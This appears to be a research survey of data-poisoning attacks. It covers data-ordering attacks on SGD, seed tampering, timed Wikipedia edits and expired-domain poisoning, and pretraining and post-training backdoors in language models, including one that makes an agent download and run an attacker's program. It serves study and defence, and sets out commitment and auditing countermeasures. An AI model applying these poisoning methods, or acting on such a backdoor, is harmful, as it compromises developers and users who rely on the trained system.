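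The student's accuracy changes abruptly. Suppose the target is the exact opposite of the teacher and the student classifies inputs by the sign of its output. The student gets every sign right until it is halfway to the target, and gets every sign wrong once it passes that point. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% as *C* drops below 1. Someone who monitors only accuracy would see nothing wrong until the model was about to fail, even though the weights had been moving all along.

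The attack is stronger with small batches. With batches of *P* examples and normally distributed inputs, the greedy attack moves the average student a fraction 1/(1 + *CP*/(*P* + 2)) of the way to the target. At *C* = 1, that is 75% for single examples, 55% for batches of ten, and close to 50% for very large batches. The attacker uses one value of *a* for the whole batch, so with a small batch it can attack more strongly when the examples suit it and less strongly when they don't. If it can choose *a* separately for each example, it moves the student 75% of the way at every batch size.

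Clean data in the same batch weaken the attack. If the attacker controls only a fraction ρ of each large batch, the student moves 1/(1 + *C*/ρ) of the way. To cross the threshold with a tenth of the batch, the attacker therefore needs the tampering penalty *C* to be ten times smaller than with the whole batch. This formula assumes the attacker doesn't know about the clean examples and so doesn't compensate for them.

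Margiotta and colleagues compared greedy attackers with attackers who knew the whole future stream. The greedy attackers tuned the weight they gave to the next step, and the best weight was close to the number of steps over which the student forgets, which was 50 in the linear experiments. With that weight, they did almost as well as the attackers who knew the future, even with batches of one. In the clustering task, Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker had in effect used a weight of 1, whereas the calculation above suggests 67.

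The comparison with perfect foresight covered linear regression and a single artificial neuron, but not a two-layer network, for which the attack with foresight was too hard to compute. Greedy attacks on image classifiers produced the same collapse in accuracy beyond a critical strength. Some of these classifiers were large pretrained networks that were learning only a new last layer. None of the learners had a defence. The attacker cared only about the long run, so the results don't show how much it could achieve before a deadline.

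### Preparing the model for a later batch

The accumulative attack of Pang and colleagues, described in the previous section, does have a deadline: the final batch, for which the attacker prepares the model. Let g(val) be the gradient of the loss on held-out data and g(last) the gradient on the last batch. For a small learning rate β, the held-out loss after the final step is approximately

loss before − β × [g(val) · g(last)]

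The two gradients usually point in similar directions, which makes the product in brackets positive, and the step improves the model. If they point in opposing directions, the step makes the model worse. An ordinary attacker alters the last batch to reverse g(last). Pang and colleagues also alter earlier batches to bring the model to a point where the two gradients oppose each other.

The attacker changes the images in each earlier batch so that the batch's gradient lines up with a sum of two directions. The first is the gradient of the clean batch, which keeps the model learning normally. The second is the direction that makes the product in brackets smaller when the learner steps against it. The attacker stops this preparation if accuracy falls below a set level, such as 80%. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a later paper on detecting the attack, notes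 that the attack avoids conspicuous changes by spreading its effect over many states of the model.

After this preparation, even a clean last batch can lower accuracy. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a clean batch normally raised accuracy slightly, from 83.4% to 84.1%. After one version of the preparation, a clean batch lowered it from 78.4% to 70.2%. Even when the attacker could alter only 10% of the images in each batch, the final step still lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 75.1%.

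In the federated simulation, a clean final batch also triggered the drop in accuracy to 28%, after 1,000 steps of preparation. Without preparation, the strongest single poisoned update under the same size limit left accuracy at about 70%. Making the limit a hundred times tighter kept accuracy at 81% despite the preparation, but tight limits also slowed ordinary learning.

Random batch order should blunt this attack, because the attacker prepares the model for one particular batch at one moment. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 500 batches of 100. If the learner reshuffles the images, those from the intended last batch scatter across the epoch, and only about one batch in five contains any of them. Clean batches in between would also undo some of the preparation. However, shuffling helps only if it happens after the attacker's last chance to tamper with the data. An attacker who can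 change batches between the shuffle and the learner can still supply its own last batch and prepare the model for it.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much mixing helps against a much weaker attacker in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks one after another, and in this study it kept no data from earlier tasks. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and corrupted the images of one class in the third task, for instance by blurring them. The attacker saw only that task, had no access to the model, and didn't know when the learner would use the data.

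When the learner trained on all ten classes together, final accuracy on the classes from the other four tasks rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. When it learned the tasks in sequence, accuracy fell by 18.5 points on the earlier tasks and 13.7 on the later ones. This was a bad case, since with another learning method the same attack lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on the earlier tasks and not at all on the later ones. Joint training confined the damage to the classes that the attacker had touched, but it did not protect those classes. Accuracy on the poisoned task fell by 47 points in joint training and only 8 in sequence.

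An offline attacker can benefit from an ordered stream without knowing the order, because the poisoned data arrives all at once. Pawlak and colleagues found that the attack depended on this concentration, since corrupting 80% of the images in the chosen classes did far less harm than corrupting all of them.

### When continual learning still converges

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies when a continual learner can still reach the right answer as the number of tasks *T* grows. The learner fits each new task with a penalty for moving away from its previous parameters, and it can choose the penalty. The attacker sees the current model and the current task's data. Whether the learner succeeds depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the perturbations are (*M* is their expected squared size in each attacked task), and whether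 they push the data in a consistent direction or average out to zero.

| Tasks attacked | Size *M* | Average push | Does learning converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all tasks | Any | Not zero | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Grows at least as fast as *T* | Zero | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed number | Any | Any | Yes, with a check that discards suspicious tasks |
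| A fixed share of all tasks | Grows more slowly than *T* | Zero | Yes |

The proofs of the two negative results use a learner that estimates a single number from one noisy label per task. Its update is the moving average from the beginning of this report, with a weight α that it can change at every step.

Suppose first that the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every label. If the influence of the learner's starting value never fully fades, the learner fails even on clean data. If that influence does fade, the learner's estimate approaches the true value plus Δ. No other learning method would help, because these labels look exactly like clean labels for a true value that is higher by Δ.

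Now suppose the attacker adds random noise with mean zero and variance *M*. The noise adds *M* times the sum of the squared final weights to the expected squared error. If the weights add up to 1, that sum is at least 1/*T*, which the plain mean achieves. The expected squared error is therefore at least *M*/*T*, so it cannot approach zero if *M* grows in proportion to *T*.

Neither of these attacks requires seeing the model or the order of the tasks, so an offline attacker could carry out both. In both proofs, the attacker also poisons every task, although a "fixed share" could be much smaller.

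When *M* grows more slowly than *T*, zero-average noise slows learning but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who sees the data still does more harm than ordinary noise, because they can put all their noise into the direction the model is most sensitive to. Hu and Duan choose the penalty to reduce that sensitivity. They prove that this gives a lower error bound than the standard penalty in a special case with unchanging conditions.

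A sudden jump in the parameters complicates the check for rare but large attacks, because it may mean either that the current task is poisoned or that a clean task is correcting damage from an earlier one. Hu and Duan therefore compare the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is too high, the learner discards both tasks and goes back to the model it had before them.

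For linear regression with poisoned labels, they prove that the expected squared error of the final parameters is at most of order

*K*² / (δ*T*)

where *K* is the number of attacked tasks and δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm on clean tasks at any point in the run. Twice as many attacks make this bound four times as large, while ten times as many tasks make it ten times smaller. The guarantee also requires that the tasks, taken together, keep providing information about every parameter.

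In experiments with image classifiers, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 tasks at random, and the check caught every attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without poison. A learner that stored some old examples and mixed them into each new task withstood these rare attacks better than one that used a standard penalty, but it did worse when the attacker often added noise to the tasks.

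The guarantee's proof requires that the attacker cannot see the next task. The score for each pair of tasks depends on the features of both, so an attacker choosing its poison for one task doesn't know exactly what the next check will measure. Hu and Duan argue that the poison must therefore be small enough to pass whatever task comes next. The guarantee doesn't carry over to an order-aware attacker, who would know the next task and could look for a large perturbation that the check would miss. The proof also doesn't rule out that an online attacker could try a large perturbation and escape detection because the next task happened to be favourable.

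## Attacks that change only the order of clean data

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker that, unlike those discussed so far, does not alter the data and only decides when the learner uses each example. In the notation of the first section, this attacker controls the order π but not the corruption *a*.

Reordering clean data can greatly change the moving-average learner's final estimate. Suppose its hundred points are fifty 0s and fifty 1s, all genuine. In a random order, the final estimate is 0.5 on average. If an attacker puts the 1s last, the estimate is 0.995, and if the attacker puts the 0s last, it is 0.005.

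### Why the convergence proof needs random batches

At each step *k*, SGD uses the gradient of one batch, *g*(*k*), to estimate ∇*L*, the gradient of the loss *L* on the whole dataset. The textbook convergence proof assumes that *g*(*k*) is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random choice of batch equals ∇*L*. A single batch gradient may point the wrong way, but such errors cancel over many steps. If an attacker picks the batches, the average can differ from ∇*L* by a bias, *b*(*k*).

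The supplement to the paper shows where the bias enters the proof. Suppose that *M* limits how fast ∇*L* changes as the parameters move. One step with learning rate η then satisfies

*L*(θ(*k*+1)) ≤ *L*(θ(*k*)) − η ∇*L*(θ(*k*)) · *g*(*k*) + (η²*M*/2) ‖*g*(*k*)‖²

Now take expectations, which turns *g*(*k*) in the middle term into ∇*L* + *b*(*k*), and add up the inequalities for *t* steps. All the losses cancel except the first and the last, and the last is at least the minimum, *L*\*. Dividing by η*t* gives, in expectation,

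average of ‖∇*L*‖² ≤ (*L*(θ(1)) − *L*\*)/(η*t*) + (η*M*/2) × average of ‖*g*‖² − average of ∇*L* · *b*

Longer training shrinks the first term on the right, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the second, but neither directly affects the third. If the bias points against the full gradient, the third term is positive, and the proof no longer guarantees that the gradient becomes small. Training may still succeed in that case, because this is only an upper bound.

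An attacker who must use every example once per epoch can't keep the bias pointing one way, because at any fixed parameters the batch gradients average out to the full gradient. It can only exploit the fact that the parameters move between steps. Take two batches with gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂ and curvature matrices *H*₁ and *H*₂, all measured at the starting point. Using batch 1 first instead of batch 2 changes the end point by approximately

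η²(*H*₂*g*₁ − *H*₁*g*₂)

Swapping the order of two examples has little effect when the learning rate η is small, but the effects can add up over the many pairs in an epoch. An attacker who can repeat or drop examples doesn't depend on this effect, because repeating or dropping them changes the sum of the gradients directly.

### Three powers and a substitute model

Shumailov and colleagues give the attacker one of three powers. It can reorder whole batches without changing their contents. It can move examples between batches while still using each one once per epoch. (They call this "reshuffling", which is easy to confuse with the learner's random reshuffling.) Or it can replace examples, so that some appear repeatedly and others never appear.

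Calculating the most harmful order would take a lot of computation, so the attacker sorts the data by loss instead, assuming that examples with a large loss usually have large gradients. If the attacker can't see the victim's model, it trains a smaller substitute on the same batches and uses the substitute's losses. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data along unchanged and keeps a copy. After that, it supplies the data from low loss to high, from high to low, or in one of two patterns that alternate between the extremes. When the attacker regrouped images this way, the substitute's losses worked about as well as the victim's own.

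Regrouping examples into new batches should do more harm than reordering whole batches. The average gradient of 32 random examples varies about 5.7 times less than the gradient of a single example, so whole batches differ little from one another. Sorting the examples before batching them produces batches that are entirely easy or entirely hard. Even a two-parameter straight-line fit never converged when trained on one example at a time, sorted by error, but it did converge with batches of four.

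### What the attacks achieved

The table shows test accuracy in percent for batches of 32, with ranges across the four sorting patterns. AGNews is a set of news texts to classify by topic. "Stored" means the attacker replayed its copy of the data from the first epoch, and "fresh" means it sorted newly drawn data every epoch.

| Dataset | No attack | Reordered, stored | Reordered, fresh | Regrouped, stored | Regrouped, fresh |
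|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 89.4–90.3 | 26.1–31.0 | 10.6–35.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 72.4–74.9 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.6–62.4 |
| AGNews | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 90.1–91.0 | 56.5–89.2 | 49.7–88.5 |

Each score comes from a single run, at the epoch with the lowest test loss, which overstates how well the attacked models performed. For image models trained on regrouped stored data, the best epoch was the first, before the attack began. In almost all later epochs, these models did little better than guessing.

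The evidence on reordering whole batches is weaker. Reordering stored batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to 24 points, more than the 15% maximum given in the paper's text, but the drop almost disappeared with fresh batches. Shumailov and colleagues point out that storing batches also freezes the random crops and rotations that the learner normally applies anew in each epoch. Without that variety, a model tends to memorise its training images, which is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, where training accuracy rose from 95.5% to over 99% while test accuracy fell. It is also consistent with the results on news texts, which involve no crops or rotations and where reordering did no harm. Much of the apparent effect of order therefore probably came from repeating identical images. Replaying stored batches in random order would show whether it did, but the results table doesn't include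 such a run.

Regrouping also worked on fresh data, so this explanation can't account for all of its effect. On CIFAR-100, the loss with fresh data was 13 to 19 points for batches of 32 and 57 to 62 points for batches of 128.

The damage can persist after the attack ends. In one experiment, the attacker interfered only in epoch 10, and training then returned to random order. Filling each batch with a single class did the most harm, but even reordering whole batches from low loss to high left accuracy about 3% lower at epoch 100.

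### A backdoor made from clean images

An attacker who can replace examples can also plant a backdoor. The attacker first calculates the gradient that a batch of images would produce with the trigger added and the labels changed, then draws 300 random batches of clean images and gives the model the one whose gradient is closest. The match is rough, but the model usually learns the trigger within three to five such batches.

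Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image. When the attacker could see the victim's model, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of images with the trigger, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target labels. Ordinary poisoning reached over 99%, and an unattacked model gave that label about 11% of the time. When the attacker used a substitute model, the rate was 56% at the same batch size and 68% at the best batch size. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed.

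A trigger made of nine white lines succeeded only 34% of the time when the attacker had access to the model, and 18% of the time without access. The attack seems to work mainly by determining which mistake the model makes on inputs unlike its training data.

### Who has this access, and what later work found

The attacker needs control of some point between the stored data and the model, which could be the operating system's file handling, the disk, the distributed storage, the sampling code or the code that fetches batches in advance. Someone who contributes web pages or images to a dataset controls none of these. The attacker also needs enough storage for a copy of the data and enough computing power to train the substitute model. If the learner goes through its data only once, the attack as described never moves from observing the data to reordering it, unless the attacker had the dataset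 beforehand.

An attacker who can control the order of the training data could often change the data as well. The advantage of changing only the order is that every example is genuine, so someone who inspects the dataset will find nothing wrong.

Order can also shift errors from one group of people to another. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict from survey data whether people had high incomes, and tracked the gap in error rates between women and men. Changes in this gap were strongly correlated (0.94) across 50 runs with the same data order but different initial weights, and almost uncorrelated (0.04) across runs with the same initial weights but different orders. The most recent batches mattered most, as in the moving average.

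They then trained the already trained models for one more epoch, ordering the data so that the later batches held three low-income women for every high-income woman. The gap widened with little change in overall accuracy, even when the learner used a standard method for reducing the gap.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a much larger effect on a toy problem. A small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 9,973 from 0.3% of all possible pairs. When the examples were reshuffled every epoch, the model got only 0.3% of test sums right after 5,000 epochs. With either of two fixed orders, one of them a random order reused in every epoch, it reached 99.5% within 659 epochs. Sorting the examples by their answers prevented learning. But reshuffling failed here too, so the experiment is better evidence that a good order can help than that a bad one can ruin a working training run.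 With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs, the reshuffled model also learned, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster.

The most recent order-only attack had a small effect. In *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker with full access to the model chose which 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits it would see first, aiming to make some of its units output zero and stop learning. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. Some of that difference may be noise, because each condition had only one run and choosing the first 20 digits did more damage than choosing the first 50. Adding 200 synthetic images that shared one label to the training set lowered accuracy to between 86% and 88% in most cases, even though the learner shuffled the data.

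### The random number generator as a target

An attacker can also target the seed that determines the shuffle. Learning the seed makes the attacker order-aware. An attacker who can choose the seed can try many beforehand and keep the one that gives the most useful order. The results of Ganesh and colleagues suggest that choosing the seed this way might be enough to pick a model that treats one group badly.

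*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys how machine-learning software chooses its seeds. PyTorch normally takes them from the operating system's supply of unpredictable data, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the clock. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, and JAX leaves the choice to the user. Clocks make poor seeds because an attacker who can narrow the starting time to ten seconds has only ten million possibilities to try if the clock counts microseconds.

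Statistical tests may not reveal a tampered random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, changed one bit in every 64 produced by the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. The altered generator passed the tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, but made certificates from randomized smoothing overstate or understate a model's robustness by a factor of up to 81. The attack targeted randomized smoothing rather than batch order, but a defender who certifies a model by simulating shuffles, as in the first section, also relies on a random number generator.

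Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, that replaces poorly seeded generators with secure ones. This raised the time for one epoch of ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds. Testing the random numbers during training raised it to 132 seconds. The tool caught a tampered routine for setting initial weights, but Prabhu and colleagues didn't try it on an attack on batch order. RNGGuard would probably miss the original attack, which can leave the generator alone and rearrange the data after the shuffle.

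### Checking the order itself

To catch that attack, an auditor has to compare the order the learner used with the order it should have used. The operator can make this possible by committing to a long random seed before training. To commit, the operator publishes a cryptographic hash of the seed, which doesn't reveal the seed but prevents the operator from switching to another one later. During training, the learner records a hash of each batch just before it computes the gradient. Afterwards the operator reveals the seed, and the auditor recomputes the order from it and compares the result with the record.

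The record has to cover the contents of each batch, because a compromised disk could return the wrong image under the right file number. The operator could also try many seeds before committing to one. Mixing in a random value that nobody could know when the operator committed would prevent this. Contributors must not learn the final seed until they can no longer change their data.

Li and colleagues also suggest auditing the order of examples, but did not test this. Redrawing the batches and random crops in every epoch, after the last point the attacker can reach, is a precaution that takes less work. In the 2021 experiments, fresh data removed nearly all the harm from reordering whole batches, but not the harm from regrouping examples into different batches.

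### Why counting altered examples is not enough

An attacker who only reorders the data stays within any budget that counts altered examples, even a budget of zero. For a dataset of fifty 0s and fifty 1s, a certificate for zero altered points correctly guarantees that the estimate cannot change as long as the order stays the same. Sorting the points can still move the estimate to as low as 0.005 or as high as 0.995.

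A certificate against an attacker who can replace examples with almost anything could count a swap of two examples as two replacements. It would then cover a few swaps, but not sorting 50,000 images by loss, which moves nearly all of them.

Reordering has no effect on a learner that ignores order. The plain mean, for example, is the same in any order, so a limit on altered examples covers reordering without adjustment. A learner can also sort the data before training, as some voting-based defences do, provided that nobody can rearrange it afterwards. Repeating or dropping examples still changes what such a learner computes, so a certificate has to count each repeat as an insertion and each omission as a deletion. The backdoor made from clean images needed three to five chosen batches, or about 100 to 160 places in the training sequence at a batch size of 32.

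## Web-scale and language-model training: what an outside attacker can time

Most people who might want to poison a language model have no access to the computers that train it. They can publish web pages, edit an encyclopedia, rate a chatbot's answers or join a shared training scheme. How the developer gathers and uses the data determines what these attackers can see and when they must finalize their poisoned contributions.

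| Pipeline | What an outsider can see | When it must commit | Closest attacker type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One web crawl, shuffled before training | Sometimes the collection schedule, never the batches | Before the crawler copies the page | Offline |
| Periodic retraining on new data | The released model, between rounds | Before each new collection | Online between rounds, offline within a round |
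| Fine-tuning on user feedback | The model's answers | When it submits each rating | The same, on a shorter cycle |
| Federated learning | The current model, in the rounds it joins | Before it returns its update | Online, usually with no choice of round |

If the developer crawls the web only once, it shuffles the data after the outsider's last chance to change it. The outsider is then an offline attacker, and usually doesn't know what else the dataset contains.

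When a model is retrained periodically, an outsider can query the released version, see whether the last attempt worked, and publish better poisoned data before the next collection. Each round's data also have a date, which some voting-based defences use. User feedback gives the outsider more frequent chances to adjust the attack. If the developer updates the model after every rating, the outsider comes close to being an online attacker, the case that motivates some of the certificates against adaptive attackers.

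In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many participants, who train it on their own data and send back updates. A dishonest participant therefore sees the model's parameters, but may not need them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that participants can inject poisoned data without direct access to the shared model.

None of these outsiders can see the training order. That would take an insider or a leaked seed. Research often assumes the attacker knows more than an outsider would. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

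### Timing the copy instead of the batch

An outsider can sometimes predict when someone will copy a page into a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied this for Wikipedia. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and instead publishes a full copy twice a month. Editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably miss the copy. But the copying followed a public schedule and a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when most articles would be copied. An edit made just before that moment stays in the copy permanently, even if editors remove it from the live site minutes later.

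The attacker has to edit an article before it is copied, but late enough that editors don't react in time. Using records of past edits and making none themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get poison into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate is conservative in its timing and in allowing only one attempt per article, but it ignores account blocks and limits on the rate of editing, which would probably stop anyone from working at this scale. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

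Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes. Wikipedia could copy its articles in a random order over a longer period, which would apply hidden randomness to data collection instead of to the batches. They calculated that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles, given that editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism. (The remaining 10.5% is more than the original 6.5%, but 10.5% is a rough average and 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate.) Wikipedia could also hold each copy back and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught in time from 50% to 90%. Neither fix works against edits that nobody notices, and an attacker who keeps reinserting text would weaken the protection from random ordering.

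An attacker can poison other datasets without timing anything. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and decide what later downloads from it will contain. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two collections with hundreds of millions of images. The maintainer can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, and six of the datasets now include hashes. But checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one older collection, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched the originals.

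Carlini and colleagues also bought some expired domains and logged the requests for a year. Most downloaders worked through the list from the first address to the last. So the owner of a few domains can see when someone is downloading the dataset and roughly in what order the images arrive. That would reveal the training order only if the learner didn't shuffle the images afterward.

An attacker who writes comments on ordinary websites has much less control. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that such a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three figures. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 72% of injected comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. The product is 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages,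 without knowing which would get through.

### A few hundred documents in random positions

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a standard way of balancing model size against data. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, got half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and found that 250 were enough.

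The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The experiments tested only three counts, so the number required could still vary by a factor of about two between sizes. But it didn't grow in proportion to the data. Earlier researchers had assumed it would when they measured poison as a percentage.

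Random placement is probably only a small disadvantage for the attacker here. The chance that none of 250 random positions falls in the last 1% of the run is 0.99^250, or about 8%, and for the last 2% it is below 1%. Even without knowing the order, an outsider with that many documents will almost certainly have some early, in the middle and near the end. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, spreading the poison out was also the most effective arrangement.

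A fixed number of documents is not enough for every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a poisoned model gets at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was roughly

Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

where ε is the share of poisoned tokens. The same number of poisoned documents is a smaller share of a larger dataset, so adding clean data reduces this kind of damage. In the simplest theory *a* would be 2: the poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the minimum of a smooth loss the extra loss grows with the square of that distance. Doubling the dataset would then cut the damage to a quarter. In the experiments *a* was not a whole number, and both *a* and *C* drifted as training went on, which Halder and colleagues explain by the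 influence of rare, extreme data. A backdoor presumably escapes this dilution because clean text almost never contains the trigger.

### What the experimenters arranged and an outsider cannot

Souly and colleagues also varied how they arranged the poisoned examples. They started the 6.9-billion-parameter model described earlier from the halfway point of its pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

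At a given density of poisoned examples per batch, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the poisoned batches came one after another or with four clean ones in between. It needed more poisoned examples in total when more of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so that packing many examples into one update wastes some of them.

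An outsider gets the more efficient arrangement without trying. If 250 documents fall at random among that model's 143,000 pretraining batches, there is about an 80% chance that no two share a batch. The earlier experiment, with four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples each, is much further from what an outsider could do, because the model saw 4,096 poisoned examples in a row.

The experimenters also controlled whether the poison came early or late in fine-tuning. Every run contained equal numbers of poisoned requests with the trigger and harmful requests without it that the model was supposed to refuse. The experimenters moved both groups together, but an outside attacker would not control the refusal examples.

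Those refusals may matter, because *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poison that has little effect until someone adds clean data. A model fine-tuned only on the poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When the poison made up only 20% of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 16% when the trigger was present. If the trigger appears in every example, nothing in the data links it to the bad behaviour in particular, so the model needs clean examples without the trigger to learn the connection. An outside attacker's success can therefore depend on data they never see, and a developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own may find nothing wrong.

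In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained DNA models on data in which the poison was sparse at first and grew steadily denser, a schedule that no outsider could impose, and tested the models along the way. No backdoor appeared until poison made up about 0.35% of all the sequences seen so far. The ones that took hold were close to fully effective by 1%. Because the total dose and the density of recent poison rose together, these thresholds can't show which mattered. A run with the same total spread evenly would help to separate them.

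The learning-rate schedule limits what late placement can achieve. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* argues similarly that studies of ordinary training data disagree about whether order matters because they differ in how large the learning rate still is at the end of training. It cites a 1.5-billion-parameter model for which a deliberate order beat random shuffling by more at a constant learning rate than under standard decay. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results fit this pattern.

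### Whether later training removes the poison

Developers train a model in several more stages after pretraining, so a backdoor has to persist through a lot of clean data. Souly and colleagues took three versions of their language-switching model, all of which had learned the backdoor almost perfectly, and continued pretraining them on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened at a different rate in each. In one version it weakened faster than in another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so the early rate of decay predicted poorly how much of the backdoor would remain.

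Clean training can also help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. A short period of clean training mostly stopped this while leaving much of the backdoor in place. When poison appears early in training, the clean data that follows has this effect without any further action by the attacker.

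Fine-tuning aimed at the bad behaviour worked much better. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the training data targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar split. Its attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data and planted several behaviours, including producing gibberish, revealing the text of a prompt and favouring certain claims. The behaviours survived the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, except for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, which safety training teaches it to refuse. The gibberish attack survived even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data.

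The obvious explanation is that later training removes what it contradicts and leaves the rest. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens and placed at random positions. They then turned the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. Their attacker knew nothing about the training recipe. The backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's program when a certain company's name appeared in a file path.

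All the later stages used clean data: fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. Afterwards, the largest model still ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test requests, compared with 52% and 13% for the two smaller models. Poison that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose was far more effective than poison written as sample conversations, which worked on only 3% of requests with the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response but don't correct a false belief. A test before fine-tuning would have missed most of the danger, because the backdoor became visible only once the models had learned the format of a conversation.

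This backdoor needed far more than 250 documents. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 20% to 1.4% when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents. In this dataset, 0.1% would be about half a million documents. Each result came from a single run. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed would stay constant as datasets grow.

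The comment-poisoning study fits the explanation less well. Its poison contained no trigger and favoured one company over a competitor, a preference that ordinary chat and safety training is not especially likely to contradict. With 0.1% poison, the favoured company gained 19 percentage points in the pretrained models, at both 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the gain was 7 points in the smaller model and under 3 in the larger. Persistence therefore fell with model size in this study, the opposite of the other study's result. The studies used different behaviours, measures and ranges of size, and nobody has yet tested the two attacks side by side.

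Pretraining data can have lasting effects without any attacker. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in the pretraining data changed a model's later behaviour, and that the effects persisted through post-training and further harmless fine-tuning.

### Choosing the stage instead of the step

An outsider rarely knows the order of the batches, but it is public knowledge that pretraining comes first, followed by fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preferences. An attacker who can reach more than one stage can use the order of the stages.

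Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the last two training stages of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same trigger in both to make the models answer harmful questions. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals among the example answers (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90% after training on those answers. Clean preference training then reduced the rate almost to zero.

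The effect returned when the attacker also reversed some of the preferences. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 23 examples) and 1% of the preference pairs gave nearly 100% success, whereas poisoning preferences alone required 2% of the pairs. The difference was larger when the developer first trained a separate reward model on the preferences and then used it to train the chatbot. Reversing 5% of the preferences had almost no effect alone, but it worked when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusals. Sanderson and colleagues describe the combined attack as better than putting the same budget into one stage, but they calculate that budget by adding percentages of two different datasets, so equal budgets may not mean equal numbers of examples.

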